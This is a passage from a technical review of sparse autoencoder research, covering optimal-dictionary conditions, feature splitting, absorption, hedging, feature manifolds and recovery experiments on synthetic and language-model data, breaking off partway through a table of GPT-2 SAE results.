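Dorrell derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet under an L1 penalty, without assuming that the data come from a true dictionary. He studies an idealised SAE in which each input gets the best possible code, so the encoder's limits don't affect the results. If a dictionary is optimal, no small change to it can lower the loss.

One such change involves two latents i and j, whose decoder directions meet at an angle θ. It lowers the activation of latent i by a small multiple ε of latent j's activation, and tilts latent j's direction towards latent i's by adding ε times latent i's direction to it. The reconstruction stays the same. The average penalty falls by εf̄ⱼ because latent i is less active, where f̄ⱼ is the average activation of latent j over all inputs. The penalty also rises by εf̄ⱼ cos θ because the tilt lengthens latent j's direction,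 and restoring unit length means raising latent j's activation. The net saving is ε(1 − cos θ)f̄ⱼ.

The change causes trouble where latent i is inactive and latent j is active, because the activation of latent i would become negative. To avoid this, one can raise latent i on every input by ε times the largest activation that latent j reaches on those inputs, and let the decoder bias subtract the excess. This increases the penalty. The original pair is stable against the whole change only if the increase is at least as large as the saving:

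$$\max_{x:\,f_i(x)=0} f_j(x)\;\ge\;(1-\cos\theta)\,\bar f_j$$

This is the main part of Dorrell's condition for a pair. The condition also sets a limit in the other direction, which matters only if latent j is active on every input where latent i is inactive. His full condition involves all the other latents together.

If latent i is a parent and latent j its child, the left side is zero, because the child is never active without the parent. The right side is above zero unless the two directions are identical. An optimal dictionary of any size therefore cannot contain both a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent that is active only on some of the same inputs. Absorption removes the conflict by making the "dog" latent inactive on labradors, while splitting replaces it with a latent for each breed. Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which the former parent latent comes to represent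 "dogs of no other listed breed".

Independent features satisfy the condition easily. A latent that is active at strength 1 on 5% of inputs has an average activation of 0.05, so the right side is at most 0.1. If the latent ever reaches strength 1 while the other latent is inactive, the left side is 1. The condition is consistent with the argument for composition because it covers only changes to the existing latents, not the addition of a new one.

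Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents for one layer of GPT-2 small, using the kind of web text it was trained on. About 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of tokens, which gave 14 million ordered pairs. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs. No pair violated the condition at either cutoff.

However, the condition is easy to satisfy. For a latent that is active on 0.5% of tokens, the right side is at most 1% of the latent's typical strength when active, so a single token on which the child is weakly active without the parent may be enough. The result therefore does not show that the SAE has reached an optimum or that it has no near-hierarchies.

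The test can fail on other data. Dorrell applied the same SAE, trained on layer 8, to activations from other layers. He found no violations at layers 7 and 9, but 22 at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4. He also found none on English Wikipedia, but some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. A latent that responds to French loan words in English text was active so widely on French Wikipedia that a latent for words such as "as" and "like" was never active without it. On English web text, these child latents were almost always active without their parents, in one case for 2,115 of the child's 2,129 activations. A hierarchy between latents can therefore come from the text a researcher chooses, even if the SAE's training data contain no such hierarchy.

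Dorrell also derives a condition on what a dictionary can leave out. A missing feature can stay in the reconstruction error if it varies widely while each existing latent is inactive, but a missing child of an existing latent cannot, because it is active only when its parent is. If the dictionary has a "dog" latent but none for "labrador", the optimal "dog" direction includes some of the "labrador" direction, even if the network represents the two as perpendicular. Adding a "labrador" latent would therefore also change the direction of the "dog" latent.

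On web text, GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 24,576 latents all met this condition by a wide margin. On code, the SAE with 768 latents clearly violated it, and the one with 24,576 violated it only slightly.

### Continuous features

The calculations so far treat a feature as present or absent, or as a single direction with varying strength. Some features have a continuous range of values that form a curved shape in activation space, called a feature manifold. The days of the week, for example, form a circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask whether common manifolds could use up latents that would otherwise represent rarer features.

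Their model assumes that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The loss is then a sum over features. If pᵢ is the prevalence of feature i, nᵢ the number of latents that serve it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) the remaining loss when it occurs, training amounts to choosing the numbers nᵢ so as to

$$\text{minimise}\ \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i n_i=m$$

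where m is the dictionary size. Michaud and colleagues accept that absorption and overlapping directions violate these assumptions in practice.

For a feature that is either present or absent, the first latent reduces the loss from 1 to λ, and further latents don't reduce it any more. The best dictionary of m latents therefore has one for each of the m most common features, and each added latent represents the next most common feature. The optimistic view of expansion factors depends on this result.

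A circle is different because adding latents can keep lowering the loss. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1 and n latents have evenly spaced directions around it. If the two nearest latents reconstruct each point exactly, the average L1 penalty is tan(π/n) divided by π/n. This falls from 1.27 for four latents to 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for 24. Each latent covers a shorter arc as n grows, which is why the practice is called tiling. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on a circle and found that they did tile it, with the loss still falling slightly until the circle had dozens of latents.

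To see what this does to rarer features, Michaud and colleagues assume two power laws. Prevalence falls with rank as

$$p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

so their α is one less than the exponent in the earlier example of the recovery principle. The loss on each feature falls with its number of latents as

$$L_i(n_i)\propto n_i^{-\beta}$$

A small β means that a feature continues to benefit, slowly, from very many latents. At the best allocation, one more latent must reduce the loss equally wherever it goes. The reduction for feature i is proportional to

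$$p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$$

Setting this equal across features gives

$$n_i\propto i^{-\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

If α is less than β, then γ is below 1 and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to m. If β is less than α, then γ is above 1 and the sum of i^(−γ) over all features is finite. The most common features then keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary becomes. The last feature to get a latent is the one for which nᵢ is about 1, so the number of features found, D(m), grows as

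$$D(m)\propto m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the exponent is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, so a dictionary with ten times as many latents finds about 6.3 times as many features, and one with a thousand times as many latents finds about 250 times as many. In a very large dictionary, the ten most common features would have about half of all latents.

Michaud and colleagues ran a numerical simulation in which a single manifold took up most of an SAE's latents. The most common feature was a manifold, and all others were either present or absent. With α = 0.5 and a much smaller β, a simulated SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million or so latents all went to the manifold.

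### Does tiling happen in real networks?

Michaud and colleagues do not say which regime real SAEs are in, because they don't know α or β for a language model. They trained SAEs on hollow spheres of various dimensions to estimate β. For spheres of dimension six to eight, β was about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents, which is low enough for tiling to take up most of a dictionary.

The result changed when they let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, as it would if a feature could be weak or strong. The loss then stopped falling once the number of latents reached about twice the number of dimensions of the manifold. For a circle, this is four latents, one for each direction along two axes. They consider this the strongest argument against the worrying regime, because some manifolds in real networks vary in strength.

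The encoder is a likely reason for the early stop. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. A boundary that cuts off a short arc at one radius cuts off a much wider arc at a larger radius, so no flat boundary isolates a narrow wedge at every radius. A TopK encoder might do so, because it keeps only the latents with the largest activations, and which latents those are can depend on direction alone. Michaud and colleagues saw the early stop with ReLU latents and with JumpReLU latents, which switch on only above a learned threshold, so the result may not extend to TopK.

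Their estimate of α is even less certain. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, latent frequency fell as a power of rank, with exponents of about −0.57 and −0.74, and from these they infer that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But their own formula sets the exponent to −(1 + α), so these values would make α negative. Absorption, composition and tiling also change how often latents are active, so the frequencies of latents may differ from those of the underlying features.

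Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of tiling in the decoder directions, which should nearly coincide if many latents share a low-dimensional manifold. Few latents in Gemma Scope had such close neighbours. In one SAE with about 262,000 latents, whenever a latent's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour was above 0.97, that neighbour was dead. In an SAE for the image model Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of latents had very close neighbours, but some of them may be plain duplicates.

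Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, located manifolds for concepts such as colour, temperature, year and day of the week in the activations of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. Moving an activation along such a manifold changed the model's output smoothly, which is evidence that the model uses the manifold. They then trained SAEs of five designs with expansion factors of 8 and 16, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance.

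For each manifold, Bhalla and colleagues picked out latents one at a time, each time taking the one that explained the most remaining variance. If a compact group of latents represented the manifold, the explained variance should level off once the number of latents reached the dimension of the surrounding subspace, but it levelled off only well beyond that number. On the manifold for years, most SAEs had some latents for the final digit, active every tenth year, and others for the decade. Bhalla and colleagues use the term "dilution" for this spreading of a manifold across overlapping latents.

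Dilution is evidence that real SAEs use more latents on a manifold than its dimension requires, but not that manifolds crowd out rarer features, since even the SAEs that stopped early in Michaud and colleagues' experiments used two latents per dimension. Bhalla and colleagues also average their main result over manifolds and designs, and do not separate the two expansion factors. A test of crowding out would have to count how many latents the same manifold gains across several dictionary sizes.

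### Where splitting would end

Splitting, composition and tiling all reduce how much activation an input needs. Dorrell considers where this leads under an L1 penalty if the number of latents is unlimited. When two latents with different directions are active on an input, a single latent that points from the decoder bias straight at the input can replace them. The direct path is shorter than the two steps combined, so the new latent gives the same reconstruction with a lower penalty. With enough latents, a dictionary with one latent for every data point therefore has the lowest possible loss.

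All data points on the same ray from the bias can share one latent, and points very close to the bias need none, so the minimum number of latents is the number of rays needed to reach the remaining points. In the picture book, with the bias at zero, there are nine rays and so nine latents. Data that vary along a single line need at most two latents, one for each direction, however many the researcher provides. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points that formed a cross in the plane, and only four became active.

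He also gives a condition for when a new latent can no longer help. He writes the penalty coefficient as 2λ, so that λ is the amount by which the penalty weakens a single active latent. If a dictionary is already locally optimal, adding latents cannot lower its loss when

$$\max_x\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert\le\lambda$$

This condition requires that no input have a reconstruction error longer than λ. At an optimum, the error has a component of exactly λ along the direction of every active latent. With one active latent, the error can therefore have length λ. With two active latents in different directions, it must be longer than λ, and if they are perpendicular, it is at least √2 λ. So the condition can hold only when every input has at most one active latent.

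The SAEs in use are far from this point. Dorrell found that the error in the GPT-2 SAE with 24,576 latents had a median component of 2.38 along the directions of active latents, close to the λ of 2.32 used in training. This part of the theory describes a real SAE well. With 40 perpendicular active latents, about as many as an average token had in the GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues studied, the error would have a length of at least 6.3λ, so further latents could still lower the loss.

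No language-model SAE has nearly enough latents to give each ray its own. Bhalla and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so an expansion factor of 16 gives 65,536 latents, or about one per 7,600 training tokens. Dorrell's guarantee that every local optimum is global requires about N²/2 latents for N data points, which is more than 10¹⁷ for 500 million tokens.

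### Endless splitting against recovery

Dorrell's limit seems to contradict the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues. Under their principle, sufficiently common atoms reappear in every larger dictionary that is close to optimal. In Dorrell's limit, latents for whole inputs eventually replace latents for single atoms. The two results' different assumptions about how the SAE enforces sparsity and how large the dictionary is could explain the conflict.

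Dorrell assumes an L1 penalty, whereas the recovery principle allows a fixed number K of active latents, equal to the number of active atoms. In the picture book, with a budget of two active latents, the six latents for colours and shapes reconstruct every picture perfectly, so their loss is zero and three more latents cannot lower it. Nine latents for coloured shapes would also have zero loss, so the budget doesn't rule out composition, but composition no longer lowers the loss. Likewise, absorption, which activates only one of a parent and child, has no advantage when the budget has room for both.

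The budget has to be large enough, however. If it allows only one active latent, the six separate latents leave an average squared error of 1, because they reconstruct either the colour or the shape. If the six latents instead represent six of the nine coloured shapes, they reconstruct those six perfectly. For each of the other three, the best available latent shares one property with the picture and leaves an error of 1.5, so the average over all nine is 0.5. Composed latents therefore give a lower error here even without a penalty or extra latents, as in Schnass's example of mixed directions. Nobody knows how many features are active in a language model, so we can't tell which budgets are large enough.

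Fixing the number of active latents per input doesn't prevent latents from spreading over manifolds either. Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on sums of artificial manifolds and varied only k, the number of active latents. Compact groups of latents represented the manifolds best when k was near 4. With smaller k, the manifolds broke up across unrelated latents, and with larger k, many redundant latents were active at each point.

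The results may also differ because they apply to dictionaries of different sizes. The recovery principle covers dictionaries with fewer latents than there are atoms, while Dorrell's limit requires about as many latents as there are rays of data. If a network has millions of features and its training text produces billions of rays, the two results can both be true, each for dictionaries of the size it covers. The richness assumption in Theorem 1 of Peng and colleagues excludes Dorrell's limit, because it requires atoms to occur in infinitely many proportions. The data then contain infinitely many rays, and no finite dictionary can have a latent for each.

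But size alone does not remove the conflict, because under an L1 penalty composition can begin long before the atoms run out. Suppose that independent features have perpendicular directions, unit strength and prevalence

$$p_i=0.1\,i^{-1.5}$$

and return to the earlier convention for λ, with λ = 0.1. The two most common features occur together on about 0.35% of inputs, so a latent for the pair lowers the average loss by about 0.0035 × 0.059, or 0.0002. A latent for the i-th feature lowers it by 0.9pᵢ, which is less than this from about i = 58 onwards. The best use of a latent beyond roughly the sixtieth may therefore be a combination, even if the network has a million features.

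Recovery would worsen gradually. In this example, the latent for the most common feature would lose only the 3.5% of its inputs on which the second feature also occurs, so it would still be active on nearly the right inputs, as recovery requires. As the dictionary grew, further combinations would remove more of its inputs. The two theories therefore disagree about the direction of change because they enforce sparsity differently, while how far an actual SAE has moved depends on its size.

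A similar compromise is possible for hierarchical features. Under the conditions of Theorem 3 of Peng and colleagues, a large enough dictionary has a latent for a common parent. Dorrell's condition rules out a parent latent that is active on all of the child's inputs, but one that is inactive on a few of them is compatible with both results.

These arguments imply that as the dictionary of an SAE with an L1 penalty grows, latents for common features should fail to activate on more of the inputs that contain those features. Growth alone should not cause this in SAEs that allow a fixed and sufficient number of active latents per input.

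## Experiments on artificial data with known features

Researchers can't check these predictions directly on a language model because no one has a list of its features, so they also test SAEs on artificial data. They choose the feature directions, decide how often and how strongly each feature is active, and add up the active directions to make activation vectors. Then they train SAEs on these vectors and compare the decoder directions with the ones they chose.

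The usual score for a feature is the cosine similarity between its direction and the closest decoder direction. For a true direction aᵢ and decoder directions dⱼ, all of unit length, the score is

$$s_i=\max_j\,\langle a_i,d_j\rangle$$

Researchers average this score over all features or count the features that exceed a threshold. Common thresholds range from 0.8 (an angle of 37°) to 0.95 (18°). Even a random dictionary scores above zero. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one to a given feature typically has a cosine of about 0.34 with it.

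Sharkey, Braun and Millidge used this score in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), an early report on toy data. They also proposed estimating an unknown number of features by training dictionaries of several sizes and finding the size at which the directions best match those of larger dictionaries. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues point out in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that most early experiments had only about twice as many features as dimensions. SAEs for language models often have expansion factors of 32 or more.

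### A dictionary of exactly the right size

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, an expansion factor of 32. Features were active independently, about 20 at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, both matching the data. The researchers compared four designs: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

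When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, and BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 at a cosine above 0.8. Yet these three designs explained about 67% of the variance in the data, which researchers might take for a reasonably good fit. BatchTopK's failure is surprising because the number of active features varied between inputs, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and BatchTopK can follow such variation while TopK cannot. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

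They then made some features more common than others, with probabilities spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

Part of this gap arises because reconstruction error weights each feature by how often it occurs, while the recovery score weights all features equally. With these probabilities, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. If the features TopK found were the most common ones, it missed more than half of the features but only about 1% of the activity. The low recovery of the other designs in this setting is partly a failure to recover rare features, but frequency cannot explain their low recovery in the setting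 with equal probabilities.

### Doubling the dictionary

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports an experiment with more than one dictionary size. Plascencia registered the plan in advance, following a protocol that Lionel Levine's research agenda on superposition posed as an open problem. The data contain 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. The features come in pairs, and a chosen fraction of the pairs are nested, meaning that one feature (the child) occurs only with the other (the parent). The experiment aimed to map which combinations of nesting, sparsity penalty and dictionary size lead to recovered features and which lead to merged ones.

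Plascencia trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty, 20 from different random starts in each of ten settings. All of them reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none achieved full recovery, which required a separate latent with a cosine of at least 0.95 for every feature. None had a latent that met the criterion for a merged pair, either. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase, because the learned directions lie some way from all the true ones. The median feature's best cosine with any latent was between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting, compared with about 0.34 expected for random directions.

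Nine of the ten settings used 256 latents and one used 512. With the same penalty and amount of nesting, doubling the dictionary raised the share of matched features from 0.001 to 0.036, or from about one feature in every four SAEs to about nine per SAE. The median cosine rose from 0.57 to 0.71. With random directions, the extra latents would have raised it by only about 0.03.

The size of this improvement depends heavily on the threshold. Lowering the cosine threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 raised the number of matched features per SAE from 15.4 to 34.3. Only SAEs with the larger dictionary had features with two close matches, and this happened in 5 of the 20.

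Doubling the dictionary size also changed the sparsity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. An average input in these two settings contained about 6 features. The smaller SAE used about 78 active latents per input and the larger one about 120, counting even extremely weak activations. Both numbers exceed the 64 dimensions of the data, and with that many active latents an SAE can reconstruct the data accurately without having the right directions.

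Plascencia also ran 3,300 shorter fits with a more common training procedure, covering all 165 settings of the protocol and dictionaries of 128, 256 and 512 latents. Again, none recovered all the features, though the 128-latent dictionaries were too small to do so. The highest average share of matched features in any setting was 0.046, with 512 latents.

Nesting made little difference, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. This result may still be consistent with the proof that absorption lowers the loss, because the proof concerns the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach. The criterion for a merged pair was also strict. A latent had to lie within a distance of 0.05 of a combination of exactly two features, so a latent that combined a parent and child with traces of many other features would not count.

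### Too few latents

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features mixes correlated features, and that the mixing gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower. They call this feature hedging. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, unlike absorption, which comes from the pressure towards sparsity.

A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose an SAE has a single latent for data with two perpendicular features of strength 1, and the latent is active at strength 1 exactly when feature 1 is present. The squared error is lowest when the reconstruction equals the average activation vector in each of the two cases. The decoder bias is then the average vector without feature 1, and the decoder direction is the difference between the two averages:

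$$d=a_1+\bigl[P(2\mid 1)-P(2\mid \text{not }1)\bigr]\,a_2$$

Here P(2 | 1) is the probability that feature 2 is present when feature 1 is. If the features are independent, the bracket is zero and the latent represents feature 1 alone. If they tend to occur together, the latent includes some of feature 2, and if they tend to exclude each other, it includes a negative amount of feature 2.

Suppose feature 2 is present on 60% of inputs with feature 1 and on 10% of the others. The bracket is then 0.5, and the latent's cosine with feature 1 is 0.89. On inputs with feature 1, the mixed latent leaves an average squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.49 for a latent that represents feature 1 alone and has the same bias. A person who interprets the mixed latent from its top examples might see only feature 1, because the latent is active on exactly the inputs that contain feature 1. Using the latent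 to change the network's behaviour would also add half of feature 2.

A second latent that represents feature 2 would remove the reason for mixing. Larger dictionaries should therefore have less hedging, but they also have more spare latents for composition and splitting. The best size could depend on which error matters more to the researcher.

Hedging also complicates tests with deliberately small dictionaries. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a large artificial benchmark with correlated features, hierarchies and superposition. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a version of it with 16,384 features and trains SAEs with 4,096 latents, on the assumption that they learn roughly the first 4,096 features. Even if they do, correlations with the other 12,288 features should distort some of the learned directions.

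### Too few or too many active latents

The same kind of error can arise when the dictionary is large enough but too few latents can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on artificial data with an average of 11 active features per input. With L0 set to 11, the SAE learned the true features exactly. With L0 at 5, it mixed correlated features in every latent, most severely in the latents for common features. With L0 at 18, it also learned some mixed directions, but many latents were correct.

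In a smaller model with a true L0 of 2, lowering the SAE's L0 to just 1.8 caused mixing. Positively correlated features gained positive components of each other, and negatively correlated features gained negative ones, as the formula for hedging predicts. As in Schnass's example, mixing occurs because it lowers the error when the budget is too small.

A researcher therefore cannot tell from a mixed latent alone whether the dictionary is too narrow or L0 is too low. Adding latents would help if the dictionary is too narrow. If L0 is too low, the added latents could end up representing combinations of features, because one latent for a combination requires fewer active latents than a separate latent for each feature.

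Peng and colleagues give an example with three features, "pet", "cat" and "dog", where every input is either a pet cat or a pet dog. A dictionary with one latent represents all three features together, with "pet" twice as strong as either of the others. A dictionary with two latents has one for "pet and cat" and one for "pet and dog". With three, it can have one latent per feature, but only if two latents can be active at once.

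Researchers comparing dictionary sizes must therefore decide how to control sparsity. A fixed L1 penalty lets L0 change with size, as it did in Plascencia's experiment. Holding L0 fixed prevents this, but if the value is too low, every dictionary may contain mixed latents. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that splitting or mixing is a general effect of size.

The number of active latents also affects recovery on *SynthSAEBench*. Korznikov and colleagues tested their four designs on it with 20 and 100 active latents. With 100, the average cosine between features and their closest latents rose from 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK and from 0.32 to 0.49 for BatchTopK. It also rose for JumpReLU and Matryoshka, but neither exceeded 0.50. Explained variance was between 0.77 and 0.95 throughout, so it was again a poor guide to how many features the SAEs had found.

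### Recovery across many sizes

Peng and colleagues varied dictionary size and sparsity separately. They made each 512-dimensional vector from exactly 8 active atoms out of a set of 4,096. A hierarchical version used 3,072 atoms, arranged in 1,024 families of one parent and two children. They trained TopK SAEs at six sizes, from 128 latents to the true number of atoms, with budgets from 1 to 32 active latents. They also varied how steeply atom frequency fell with rank.

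To test the recovery principle, they ranked atoms from most to least common and found the largest n for which an SAE had recovered at least 90% of the n most common atoms. They counted an atom's direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with a latent's direction was at least 0.9. They also scored activations, requiring an F1 of at least 0.8 between the inputs where the atom was active and those where the latent was active. They report that the SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

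In the version without hierarchies, with a budget of 8 and a frequency exponent of 1.6, between 93.6% and 96.1% of latents persisted, meaning that they had a match in every larger SAE, judging by activations. This high persistence fits the expectation that growth alone should not disrupt latents when the budget is fixed and sufficient. Persistence alone shows only that the dictionaries agree with each other, but here the comparison with the true atoms supports it. For a dictionary of 2,048 latents, the theorem's condition would guarantee only about 24 atoms, even with its constant C set to 1.

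In the hierarchical version, activations persisted for at least 91.9% of latents at every size. Directions persisted less often in small dictionaries, for 61.5% of latents at size 128 compared with 91.8% at size 2,048. Hedging may partly explain this. If a parent always occurs with one of two equally likely children of the same strength, a single latent for the family has a cosine of 0.82 with the parent. A match required 0.8, so slightly more distortion would prevent one.

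When the budget was far below 8, the persistence of activations fell more than the persistence of directions, so comparing only decoder directions would miss part of the change.

### Estimating the number of features in a small network

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues studied a small trained network, which is a step closer to a language model because it forms its own features. The network solved three parity tasks, each of which was to report whether four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. They trained SAEs on its hidden layer of 64 neurons, with dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents, or 0.5 to 16 times the layer's width.

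They did not count latents directly. Let pᵢ be latent i's share of the total activation over all inputs. The number of effective features is

$$F=e^{H},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

If ten latents have equal shares, F is 10. Unused latents add nothing to F, and latents that are hardly ever active add almost nothing. If every latent split into two equally active halves, F would double.

With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01, it kept rising over the whole range. Bereska and colleagues attribute this rise to the SAE splitting single features into arbitrary pieces. A coefficient of 10 suppressed the features altogether. The number of features a researcher infers by varying the dictionary size can therefore depend on the sparsity penalty.

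One would expect a plateau if the network had a fixed number of features and the SAE had found them. But F doesn't compare latents with known features, so a stable number of mixed latents would also give a plateau. The SAEs also shared weights between encoder and decoder, which may prevent absorption. Standard SAEs have separate weights, so they might behave differently.

### Why the results differ

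Results conflict on whether a dictionary of the right size is enough to recover the true features. With the right size and L0, sparse autoencoders recovered the features exactly in *Sparse but Wrong*, but mostly failed to in the experiments of Korznikov and colleagues. Interference between features may explain some of the difference. Two random unit directions in n dimensions have a typical inner product of about 1/√n, so k active features shift the reading of another feature by about √(k/n) of a feature's strength.

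| Experiment | Dimensions | Features | Active per input | Interference, √(k/n) | SAE design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 0.45 | Four designs | TopK recovers 99.9%, the others almost none |
| Korznikov and colleagues, unequal frequencies | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 0.45 | Four designs | TopK recovers 43%, the others 7–9% |
| Plascencia | 64 | 256 | 4 to 8 | 0.25 to 0.35 | ReLU with L1 | At most 3.6% matched in the main experiment |
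| Peng and colleagues, no hierarchy | 512 | 4,096 | 8 | 0.13 | TopK | Over 93% of latents persist, by activations |

At an interference of 0.45, an encoder whose weights equalled the true directions would give readings above half strength for about 400 absent features and most of the 20 present ones. At 0.13, such false readings are rare. TopK still recovered nearly every direction at 0.45, so the SAE's design and training also matter. No experiment in the table varied interference while keeping the design fixed.

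Correlation explains less of the disagreement. Korznikov and colleagues used independent features, and three designs still failed. Plascencia found no matched features in the setting without nested pairs, while the SAE in *Sparse but Wrong* recovered correlated features perfectly when L0 was set correctly. Correlation seems to matter mainly when the dictionary or L0 is too small, because it then determines which features get mixed.

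Plascencia tried longer training in the best setting with 256 latents, and doubling the number of updates raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. The amount of data could still matter for rare features, since each child feature occurred only about 256 times in the training set of 262,144 vectors.

The threshold can also change how many features count as recovered. In that setting, about 23 of the 256 features had a match at a cosine of 0.90, but only about one did at 0.95. Different experiments use thresholds of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, so their recovery rates are hard to compare.

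### From artificial data to real networks

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, arguing that an SAE design that fails when features are linear by construction is unlikely to work on a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues likewise argue that more realistic data would only be harder. Correlations and hierarchies among features plausibly do make data harder, but artificial data can also be harder than real activations. Training can arrange a network's feature directions to limit interference, as in the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, where five features formed a pentagon. Random directions have no such arrangement, so an SAE that fails on them might do better on a real network.

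Success on artificial data may not predict success on real language models. Korznikov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions in which they fixed or nearly fixed some weights at random values. The restricted versions remained competitive on standard tests, as did restricted versions of designs that had failed on artificial data. The researchers conclude that TopK's advantage on artificial data came from the simplified data.

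Most of these experiments also leave out feature manifolds, so they cannot show how many latents a curved feature would take up as the dictionary grows. All the recovery scores are measured against a finite list of features that the researcher wrote, so they can show whether an SAE would find canonical units if a network had them, but not whether a language model has any.

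## Training the same model's autoencoder at many sizes

Real networks have no list of true features to score against, so researchers usually measure the dictionary as a whole. They train several SAEs with different numbers of latents on the same activations, then compare reconstruction error, the number of latents in use, and how often each latent is active. They also measure how well the network predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. Each of these measures can change for more than one reason as the dictionary grows.

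### The first wide sweep

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the 512-neuron layer of their small language model, which gives expansion factors of 1 to 256. They measured how much of the layer's contribution a dictionary preserved by comparing how much the model's predictions worsened when they replaced the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and when they set them to zero. The dictionary of 4,096 latents preserved 79% of the contribution, and the largest, with 32 times as many latents, preserved 94.5%. They expected a long tail of features, so that each further gain would take more latents than the last.

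The larger dictionaries also had narrower latents. One of the 512 latents in the smallest dictionary responded to "the" in mathematical prose and made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. The dictionary of 16,384 latents had one version of this latent for machine learning, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and another for gravitation and field theory, which did the same for "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". An even larger dictionary had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. Latents merged as well as split from one size to the next, so the changes did not form a simple tree.

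Bricken and colleagues considered two explanations for these latents. The L1 penalty may produce them through feature composition, or the model itself may represent combinations such as "the" in physics text. If the model represented "the" and physics separately, it could only add their effects on the next word. Representing the combination directly allows a sharper prediction. Bricken and colleagues thought the second explanation was at least partly right.

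They also qualified their conjecture about true features. If some features are manifolds, no finite list of directions describes them uniquely, and they suggested that this might explain why splitting continued. In that case, there may be no definite number of features.

The larger dictionaries contained rarer latents too, which Bricken and colleagues took as a sign that they had not exhausted the model's features. Much of this effect is simple arithmetic, however. If qᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i is active, the average over a dictionary of m latents is

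$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i=\frac{L_0}{m}$$

Unless L0 grows as fast as m, latents have to become rarer on average, whether they represent rare features or pieces of common ones.

### Rare concepts and large dictionaries

A concept's frequency in the text is more informative, since it does not depend on the SAE. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They report that rarer concepts appear to need systematically larger dictionaries before an SAE has a latent for them. For example, Leask and colleagues note that a larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

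We would expect this if each added latent represented the next most common feature, as in the allocation model for present-or-absent features. The slope of the relationship would also help show how many of the new latents represent new features. If feature frequency falls as rank to the power −1.5, a dictionary ten times as large should reach concepts about 32 times as rare. If many of the new latents went to splitting or tiling, the concepts it reached would be less rare than that.

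It can be hard to tell whether a latent in a larger SAE is new or split from one in a smaller SAE. One latent in the 1-million SAE responds to popular tourist attractions, including the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. The 34-million SAE has a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that is also weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The second latent might represent a feature that the smaller dictionary lacked, or it might be a piece of the first. A frequency curve doesn't distinguish these cases, because it shows only whether a concept has its own latent.

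### Diminishing returns in GPT-2 small

Leask and colleagues used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, each twice the size of the one before, with the same sparsity penalty and 300 million training tokens each. The last column of the table shows how much the model's predictions worsen when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, as a fraction of how much they worsen when every activation is replaced by its average.

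| Latents | Expansion factor | L0 | Squared error | Fall in error from previous size | Prediction loss not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1 | 35.2 | 2.72 | | 12.4% |
| 1,536 | 2 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 18% | 8.5% |
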